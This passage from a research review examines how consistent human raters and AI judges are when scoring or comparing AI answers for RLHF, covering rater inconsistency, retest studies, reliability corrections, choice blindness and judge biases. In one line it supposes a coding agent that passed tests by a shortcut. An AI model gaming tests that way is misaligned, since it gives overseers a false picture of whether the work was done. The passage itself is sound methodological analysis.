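Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

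Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items by using a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measuring how closely two lists matched (1 is a perfect match). They set the cut-off at 0.9 for PRISM and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
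|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures don't fit together. If four-fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to average at least about 59 points apart for the overall average to be 23.7. An appendix reports very different totals for the same 0.9 cut-off, with 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were at least 15 points apart. The average gap and the median rater's rate fit this larger set much better and probably come from it.

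The larger set may contain few true repeats. In PRISM, up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant scored all their answers together. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of answers scored this way, close to the appendix's total of 43,933. If Ghafouri and colleagues matched items mainly on the participant's message, most of their pairs would be different answers to the same message. Participants who scored those answers differently were doing what the task asked.

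The smaller set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical messages, but only 65 also had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model.

### The 44 exact repeats

In these 44 cases, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into the four categories of their taxonomy.

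| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

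The researchers kept only repeat ratings that differed by at least 15 points, and 57% of these large inconsistencies looked like non-attitudes. Because the table leaves out everyone who gave similar scores, it doesn't show how often people contradict themselves when they score an identical answer again.

The classification also rests on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues coded the kind of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the answer conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The researchers take the strong link between content and classification as some support for the taxonomy, but the coding makes that link almost inevitable, because a coder who assumes that nobody has a preference about greetings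 has to classify inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

Some of these cases may also not be repeats over time, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues describe them. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers per turn, both from the model the participant had rated highest. Sometimes the model will have written the same text twice, and the participant will have scored both copies side by side. That probably happened in some of the 44 cases, since a participant is unlikely to have typed the same specific remark about insurrection in two conversations. Scores given side by side can reveal careless rating, but not whether a preference lasts.

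A participant shown two identical answers might also have moved the sliders apart to pick one. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the answers they chose and 54.1 to the rest, while an AI judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. Participants may have exaggerated small differences to separate the answers. But the highest-scoring answer in the opening turn automatically became the chosen one, so a large gap would appear even if nobody exaggerated.

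Kirk and colleagues also checked for exact repeats and, by coincidence, found 44 cases too, but their set is different. It consists mostly of identical answers from two models of the same family, and it includes repeats with matching scores. The median gap was 1 point and the average was 5.8, compared with an average of 35.4 when different people scored the same answer. Nearly all of the repeats appeared on the screen together, so the small gaps mainly show how precisely people can place two sliders. They also show that selection skewed the other set toward large gaps, since 15 points is an unusual gap for identical answers, at least when people see them together.

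### Similar requests with different wording

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. Raters can be right to give the two requests in those four pairs very different scores. In one pair, about a school's student records, raters scored the request for broader personal details 23 points higher on average than the request about grades.

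According to the appendix, raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The overall count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes them. So in about 44% of the "inconsistent" pairs, the rater had made a distinction that the researchers themselves expected. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definition would put 255 pairs between 16 and 30 points apart, more than the total number that differed by at least 15.)

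The three equivalent pairs are more informative. Of 281 observations, 70.8% were within 15 points, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

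Raters agreed that the questions about Goldman Sachs were harmless, which left little room for inconsistency. For the app, many individuals changed their scores a lot, but the average barely changed. Random error would produce this pattern, but so could raters reacting to the wording in opposite ways. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and one rater scored the two requests 100 and 0. Errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a score can't fully explain the fall in the average.

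But the pairs may not be fully equivalent. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each request. Two similar requests in the dataset may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness. One of the app requests asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". A rater could reasonably find the second more worrying. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen the result.

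They also asked 15 people to score reworded items. Two of them gave equivalent requests scores at least 15 points apart. The sample is too small to add much evidence.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of requests, removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. If that held generally, such raters would greatly affect what models learn to refuse.

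The reported 18.6% comes from a simulation in which Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They then compared the verdicts of all raters with those of the more consistent half and the less consistent half. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 (7.3%) when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% looks like the sum of the two, but only the 11.3% corresponds to removing inconsistent raters. They had also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests, on which a modest shift in scores can change the verdict.

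The simulation measures inconsistency without using repeated answers. It divides the variance of a person's scores within a harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected for random sets of requests scored by the same person. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes.

Suppose a theme contains five requests, from mild to severe. A rater who scores them all 80 will look perfectly consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look inconsistent, even if the second would give the same scores next week. The ratio may therefore separate people who judge by topic from people who judge each request on its details.

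The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. It could also be that people who react to a topic as a whole are stricter than people who look at the particular request. In that case, a developer who removed the "inconsistent" raters would be choosing one group's standard over another's. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of who had a high ratio, so the developer couldn't easily tell from raters' profiles whose views they were removing.

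### Asking again after three days

A direct retest is simpler to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
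|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The raters had good reason to have preferences, because they were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed in substance. Even so, they did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences when asked again three days later.

The 68.0% agreement is better than it first looks, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same, as they did in 18% of the main study's usable judgements. If they had answered at random with that rate of ties, they would have picked the same side only about 41% of the time. Some of the 24 failures may also have been changes to a tie rather than to the other side. But the sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68.0% is about 11 percentage points either way. In practice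 it is somewhat larger, because the 75 judgements came from only ten people.

Strong preferences were steadier than slight ones, as the noise view predicts, though the difference could be due to chance in a sample this size. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, where it predicted people's choices 72.8% of the time. That is close to how often people agreed with themselves, but it doesn't mean the model had reached the limit. Suppose each answer matches a stable preference with probability q and ties play no part. Two answers then agree with probability

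q² + (1 − q)²

and setting this equal to 0.739 gives a q of about 0.85. A perfect model of those stable preferences would predict about 85% of single answers, and the remaining 15% would look like the model's mistakes.

### Correcting for unreliability

Even without a retest in each format, researchers can calculate how repeatable answers would have to be to explain a given conflict between formats. The most suitable data come from Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose 33 human raters judged the same pairs in both formats at different times. The two sets of preferences had a correlation of 0.55.

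In that experiment, the same person's verdicts in the two formats agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.50. Two different people agreed at 0.38 when both sets of verdicts came from ratings, and at 0.40 when both came from comparisons. Changing the person therefore reduced agreement more than changing the format did, which is another reason to be cautious about the 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where different people worked in each format.

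Noise in either format lowers the correlation between them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this:

r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between the formats, and r_xx and r_yy are the formats' reliabilities, meaning the correlation between two rounds of answers by the same people in the same format. r_true estimates how strongly the formats would correlate if the answers contained no random error. Independent errors lower the observed correlation because they make each set of answers more spread out without making the two sets move together.

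The last column below converts each correlation r into a share of reversals, meaning pairs of answers that the two measures rank in opposite orders. This share is arccos(r)/π if the differences between answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero and nobody declares a tie.

| Reliability of each format | Correlation after correction | Reversals that would remain without noise |
|---|---|---|
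| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 31% |

So an observed correlation of 0.55 could mean that the format makes no difference, or that it reverses the preference on a quarter of pairs or more. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the reliabilities, which Dsouza and Kovatchev couldn't measure because each person used each format only once. Under the formula's assumptions, the two reliabilities can't both be below 0.55, since the corrected correlation would then exceed 1.

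The three-day retest is the only direct one available, and it is too small to show whether noise explains the whole conflict between formats. By the same conversion, its 68% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.54, in which case noise would explain all of it. But the upper end of the margin of error, 79%, corresponds to a reliability of about 0.79, in which case the corrected correlation would be 0.70, with reversals on a quarter of pairs. Using the retest here would also require assuming that different people judging different answers were equally consistent.

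The correction also assumes that the errors on each occasion are independent, and in practice they may not be. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more reliable than they are, and the correction will then overstate the effect of the format. Raters who misread an output in the same way in both formats will raise the observed correlation, which hides part of that effect. If raters change their minds between sessions, measured reliability falls even though nobody made an error.

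### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format. They could then measure how often each person's two sets of ratings favour the same answer, how often their two sets of comparisons do, and how often a rating and a comparison do.

Leaving ties aside, suppose that ratings repeat 68% of the time and comparisons 82%. If there is one stable preference and errors are equally likely on every pair, each rating matches it 80% of the time and each comparison 90%. The two formats should then agree on

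0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74%

of pairs. If they do agree about that often, the conflict needs no explanation beyond noise. If they agree on only 60%, then something about the change of format is altering the answers. A researcher who repeated only the comparisons would wrongly expect 82%.

If some pairs are hard to rate and others are hard to compare, agreement across formats can fall below the predicted 74% even when every error is random. Averaging many people's judgements of each pair would help to distinguish random error from a real effect of the format.

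The average time between two answers also has to be the same within a format as across formats. If people always gave both ratings in the first week and both comparisons in the second, answers in the same format would be closer together in time than answers in different formats, and any drift in people's views would look like an effect of the format. Four evenly spaced sessions, two for each format, can be ordered in six ways, and using all six equally often makes the average gaps equal.

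Ghafouri and colleagues recommend waiting one to two weeks before a full retest, and placing at least 20 other items between repeats in routine work. Raters should see one answer at a time, rather than several at once as in PRISM, so that they don't rate each answer by comparing it with the others.

This is all inexpensive by the standards of AI development. Having ten people rate both responses in 300 pairs twice, and compare each pair twice, would take 18,000 judgements. That would cost $9,000 at 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example. In the same example, repeating 5% of the items in an ordinary $5,000 labelling job adds $250. Those repeats would give a developer a baseline for one format, but they couldn't show whether the other format measures the same preference.

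## Whether changing the question changes the judgement or only its expression

If researchers ran that experiment and found that people agree with themselves more often within a format than across formats, the format would be changing their answers. Raters might value the outputs the same under each question but turn those values into answers differently, or the question might change how much they value the outputs.

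If people's values stay the same whichever question they are asked, a developer who knows how the answers to each question depend on those values can infer the values from the answers. Opposite answers to two questions may then reflect the same values. If the question changes the values themselves, there is no single set of values to infer from both answers.

### A game with known rewards

This is hard to study with text because nobody knows in advance what a rater values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a simple computer game in which they set the points for driving a van around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. People learned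 the rules by driving the van, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

Even someone who knows all the points can compare two paths in several ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three rules, which they call preference models:

- Partial return is the sum of the points earned along the path. Most research on RLHF assumes that people use this rule.
- Regret measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available, added up over the path.
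- Change in expected return is the points earned along the path, plus the best score obtainable from where it ends, minus the best score obtainable from where it began.

In symbols, r is the reward for a move, V\*(s) is the best average score obtainable from position s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best average score obtainable after making move a there:

partial return = Σ r

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

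change in expected return = Σ r + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

Each quantity can replace the utility in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret.

Suppose the van starts six cells from its destination on ordinary road, so the best possible score is 44. Path A goes three cells the wrong way, with a coin in the last cell. Path B goes three cells towards the destination.

| | Path A | Path B |
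|---|---|---|
| Points along the path (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best score from where the path ends | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible total | 39 | 44 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

A's partial return is 1 point higher than B's, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A's regret is also 5 points higher, so when the formula uses regret instead, A's chance is less than 1%.

Change in expected return agrees with regret here because no outcome is random. In another version of the game, tunnels carry the van to a random exit. Suppose the best score from the van's position is 47, and a free tunnel leads with equal chance to a spot worth 49 or a spot worth 29. The tunnel is worth 39 on average, so entering it is a bad decision, with a regret of 8. But if the van comes out at the better spot, its expected return has risen by 2. The lucky tunnel is therefore better than a sensible drive when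 judged by change in expected return, but worse when judged by regret.

So people could prefer A when asked one question and B when asked another while agreeing on what every coin and cell is worth. A reward model trained with the right rule for each question could learn the same point values from both sets of answers. If it were trained with partial return when people were using regret, it would learn from their preference for B that a coin makes a cell worse.

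### Three ways to change people's answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards a chosen rule in three experiments. In the first, they displayed each path's score or regret next to it, without telling people to use the figure. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them 18 practice comparisons, 12 of them with feedback. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment had a control group that received none of these interventions.

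The table shows how often people's answers matched the target rule in the experiments with displays and training.

| Change | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
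| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

In the display experiment, different people judged different pairs of paths, so differences between the pairs could explain part of the effect. All three groups in the training experiment judged the same 500 pairs.

Training also changed the final question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", but people trained on partial return answered "Which path has the highest score so far?" The second is a question of fact, so their answers naturally followed the score more closely. This change doesn't show that they had come to prefer different paths.

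In the last two rows, people trained on the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different points. Training on regret had no effect there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return. But they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time.

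The experiment on wording is the most similar to the conflicts between formats, and it had the weakest results. Each group had nine people, who each judged about 50 pairs. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. The significance test also treats the more than 400 answers in each group as independent, although they came from only nine people, so one or two unusual people could have had a large influence.

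In the game with tunnels, which had ten people per group, neither new question moved answers significantly towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to use change in expected return, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret. A developer who chose that wording and assumed it had worked would apply the wrong correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred a path that hit a sheep. This removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment. In the training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

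Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward models on the answers. In most cases, a reward model that assumed the target rule led to near-optimal driving more often when people had been steered towards that rule. The exception was training people to use partial return, which made their answers fit the rule better but produced reward models that did worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, which can leave some features of the reward undetermined.

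### Whether the values stayed fixed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their changes affected how people used the reward function, not the reward function itself. The design supports this, because they set the points, taught everyone the same ones and excluded people who misunderstood them. In the main experiments, each group's answers also fitted its target rule better than any other group's answers did. If a change had only taught people the points better, their answers should have fitted every rule better.

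In a survey after the training experiment, people trained on partial return rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). They averaged 4.2, while the group trained on regret averaged 6.3 on the equivalent question. People trained on partial return had therefore learned to answer by a rule that many of them only partly accepted, which adds some evidence that training changed the expression and not the judgement.

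However, nobody asked the trained groups to return to "Which path do you prefer?" If their answers had then matched the control group's, the case that their values had stayed fixed would be much stronger. People also had little room to change their minds in the game, because the experimenters had told them what a coin was worth. Nobody tells a rater comparing two letters to a landlord how much warmth and thoroughness are worth, so a question that mentions warmth might make it matter more to the rater.

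Most RLHF for language models also differs from the game in structure, because it treats an answer as a single step. The preference models then no longer differ as they do for paths. The distinction could still matter for AI agents that work through many steps. For example, a rater might compare a coding agent that has already passed two tests by a shortcut with one that has passed none but has laid better groundwork.

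Researchers have interpreted the same experiments in opposite ways. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites them as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that answers to different questions could be combined because each contains something true. In a lottery, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Both interpretations fit the shift in people's answers, because the experiments didn't measure values separately from those answers.

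### What raters believe about the system

A change in circumstances can also alter people's preferences by changing what they believe. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters consider how capable the system is. In the regret model, people judge a decision as if the system will act perfectly afterwards, whereas in the paper's belief-based model, people judge it by how well they expect the system to act.

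Two raters who agree on the value of time and safety can still give opposite answers if they expect different crash rates. Suppose that, compared with a slow route, a fast route is worth 10 points more if a self-driving car completes it safely and 100 points less if the car crashes. A rater who expects a crash on 5% of fast drives should prefer the fast route, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A rater who expects a crash on 20% should prefer the slow route, since 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12.

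Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each with one faster car and one more cautious car. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 per group after attention checks and balancing.

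People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious average answer about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't show whether the video affected less confident answers in the same way.

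Dandekar and colleagues interpret this as a change in beliefs about the car. After the videos, people wrote about which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored the comments from the group that had seen the crash as less positive about safety. But watching a crash could also make people care more about safety in general. To test this, another group could watch a crash involving a different car and be told that it is unrelated to the car they will judge. If they became just as cautious, beliefs about the car's ability would not explain the effect.

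If raters' beliefs are the explanation, a developer can correct for them or give raters better information. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the system can do. In their simulations, an agent that moved at random half the time did better when the simulated rater knew this (average return −7.4) than when the rater assumed it never moved at random (−8.5).

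Raters may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool in which people who believed their responses would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it desirable norms. Telling raters what their answers are for can therefore change their answers without changing their preferences.

### Wording, scales and order in judgements of text

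Recent experiments on text show that people's answers depend on how they are asked, but rarely show why. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people score reworded requests, using the same question about harm throughout. The average effect was medium-sized, at 0.64 standard deviations, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs of requests. Because only the requests were reworded, the experiment doesn't test whether the wording of the question affects raters' answers.

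The numbers on a scale can change ratings too. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at each end were the same. People may take a negative number to mean that something is bad, but a low positive number to mean only that there isn't much of it. The numbers therefore seem to change only how people express their judgement. If the −5 to +5 scale raises every rating without changing their order, a developer can correct for this by comparing only ratings made on the same scale.

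The influence of preceding items is harder to correct for. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who had scored several highly subjective texts in a row reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The annotator may have used the scale differently after the extreme examples, or the texts may really have seemed less subjective. The scores would look the same either way, and the report comes from one person.

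Larger experiments have used AI judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four AI judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders and choose a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the set-up, whereas choosing by coin toss would reverse 50%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had AI judges score stories and summaries on several criteria at once. The order of the criteria in the prompt significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

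If an AI judge starts each judgement from the same model with no memory of the last one, these effects can't be lasting changes in the judge. The judge still may not have a fixed value for each summary. For example, if its verdict depends entirely on position, averaging over both orders gives a tie because it has no underlying preference between the summaries.

Survey researchers test questions before relying on the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly a form of survey research but falls short of that field's standards, including the standard that a question should measure what it is meant to measure.

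### When people don't notice a swapped answer

Wu used a method called choice blindness to test how well raters understood their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify their choice. In four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

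People pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). Wu used AI models to classify the justifications and checked the results by hand.

| Justification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a person had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The person praised this answer as "specific and accurate" because of that detail.

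Such cases show that people can defend an answer they rejected moments earlier. But more justifications drew on the original choice than on its replacement, so many people remembered something of what they chose and why. Some may not have reread the page. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and Wu counted a swap as detected only when the justification mentioned it. Nine people who never mentioned a swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

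Failing to notice a swap shows weak memory or poor monitoring, not that the original choice was arbitrary. A diner who doesn't notice that the waiter brought the wrong wine may still have had a reason for choosing the one they ordered. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which suggests the two answers in many pairs were close in quality. Swaps between similar answers are easier to miss.

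Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether the swaps changed what people preferred. Earlier studies did ask people to choose again. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people pick the more attractive of two faces and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. According to the research group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), when people chose again, they came to prefer the face they had originally rejected. Wu also cites a study in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues note that earlier studies found people liked the swapped-in option more within seconds of the choice, which doesn't show that the change lasts.

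Noise can also look like a change of preference. Suppose someone likes picture A slightly more than picture B but gives both a 5. They will probably pick A if they have to choose, and will probably give A the higher score if they rate both again. Choosing A would then seem to have made them like it more. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* discusses avoiding this by having people choose without knowing what the options are, so that their choice contains no information about what they already liked.

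Results from blind choices are mixed. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports that Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan found that people rated an option higher after a blind choice, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no significant change among 44 people who chose blindly between landscapes they liked equally.

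Random swaps also avoid the problem, as long as researchers compare all the swapped trials with all the others. If they look only at the swaps that people missed, they may select pairs on which people had weak preferences and would often have changed their minds anyway.

### A test for text

Repeating Wu's experiment and asking people to choose again a week later would help show whether the swap changes their preferences. Suppose they stick with their original choice on 70% of the pairs that were not swapped. If they also do so on 70% of the swapped pairs, the swap has shown that they monitor their choices poorly but has not changed what they prefer. If the figure for swapped pairs falls to 55%, being told that they chose the other answer has changed what they prefer, or at least what they are willing to say they prefer.

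A similar test could compare question formats. Researchers would randomly assign raters to spend a session either rating or comparing letters, some thorough and dry, others short and warm. A few days later, both groups would answer one common question about new letters of both kinds, so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer.

Suppose the thorough letter wins 60% of the time in the ratings and 45% in the comparisons. If both groups later choose it 52% of the time, the format had no lasting effect. If the ratings group chooses it 57% of the time and the comparison group 47%, the earlier format changed how people judge afterwards. Detecting this 10-point gap reliably would take about 390 raters per group if each judged one new pair.

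Finding no lasting effect would not prove that people already had fixed values, because they might form a new preference each time they are asked. Researchers would therefore also have to specify how each format turns values into answers, and test whether the weights for thoroughness and warmth estimated from the ratings predict how people compare other letters.

If those predictions are as accurate as predictions from weights fitted to comparisons, the format has probably changed only the expression, and a developer can pool the data after correcting for it. If fitting the comparisons consistently requires different weights, and the difference is larger than people's inconsistency within each format, the question has changed the judgement, even if the effect disappears by the next day. The developer then has to decide which set of weights the model should learn.

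## Whether one format deserves more trust than the others

A developer choosing between two sets of weights might look for a format that works better. It could help judges find the right answer where there is one, help them ignore features that shouldn't count, record more accurately how much better one answer is than another, or produce better models. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from AI judges, because researchers can question them thousands of times and give them answers of known quality.

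### Features that should not count

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily a change of tone sways four open-weight AI judges from 2024. They took pairs of answers to general questions and noted which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its errors. When the judges compared the answers again, they changed their preference about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores changed only about 9% of the time.

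A low rate of change isn't enough to recommend ratings, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference. The experiment also had no control that reworded answers without changing their tone, so some of the 35% may be a response to rewording alone. And when a question is open-ended, tone can be a fair reason to prefer one answer over another.

A second experiment used answers with a known difference in quality. Each prompt contained three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three rules, and others broke one, two or all of them. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only the rules. When the answers had the same tone, the judges usually favoured the one that followed the rules in both formats. When the worse answer was more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially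 if it broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate.

This is good evidence for trusting ratings on tasks where a judge can check one answer without seeing another. Errors such as a wrong dose may still be easier to catch in a comparison.

When both answers in a pair followed every rule, their scores were identical 85% to 93% of the time. In comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although ties were allowed. Tone is one of the few remaining differences between answers that are equal by the stated criterion, and asking judges to compare them may draw attention to it.

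Scores can be wrong even when they are steady. In a further test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by the judges' verdicts, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the comparison-based ranking and less in the score-based one. But the score-based ranking had initially placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

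### What coarse scores miss

A tie is the right verdict only if the answers really are equal. On a coarse scale, answers that differ slightly can tie too.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured what such ties cost a developer who uses an AI judge to select the best of several answers. The measure is called recovery:

recovery = (value of the judge's pick − value of a random pick) / (value of the best answer − value of a random pick)

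If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0%.

The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, its scores tied 59.8% of the time and its comparisons 3.9% of the time. Recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though one answer was better according to the reference labels. The comparisons produced a winner in nearly all of these pairs and matched the labels 78.5% of the time. The judges' reluctance to declare ties led to errors in the formatting experiment, but it helped here because the answers in most of these pairs did differ in quality.

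Comparisons did worse than scores when the judge had to choose among four answers. In a pilot with 40 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare all six possible pairs for each prompt. Recovery was 68.6% for comparisons and 79.8% for scores, and the comparisons used about twice as much text. With a smaller judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for comparisons and 26.2% for scores. Both samples are small. GPT-5's scores recovered only 21.0% in the main test of 5,000 prompts, so the pilot probably also differed from it in some way other than size.

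The reference labels are themselves estimates of quality. Landesberg also used 512 maths problems, each with 32 answers marked correct or incorrect, which could have provided a fairer test. But the judge only scored those answers, with a recovery of about 30%, and did not compare them with each other.

### Repeating the question

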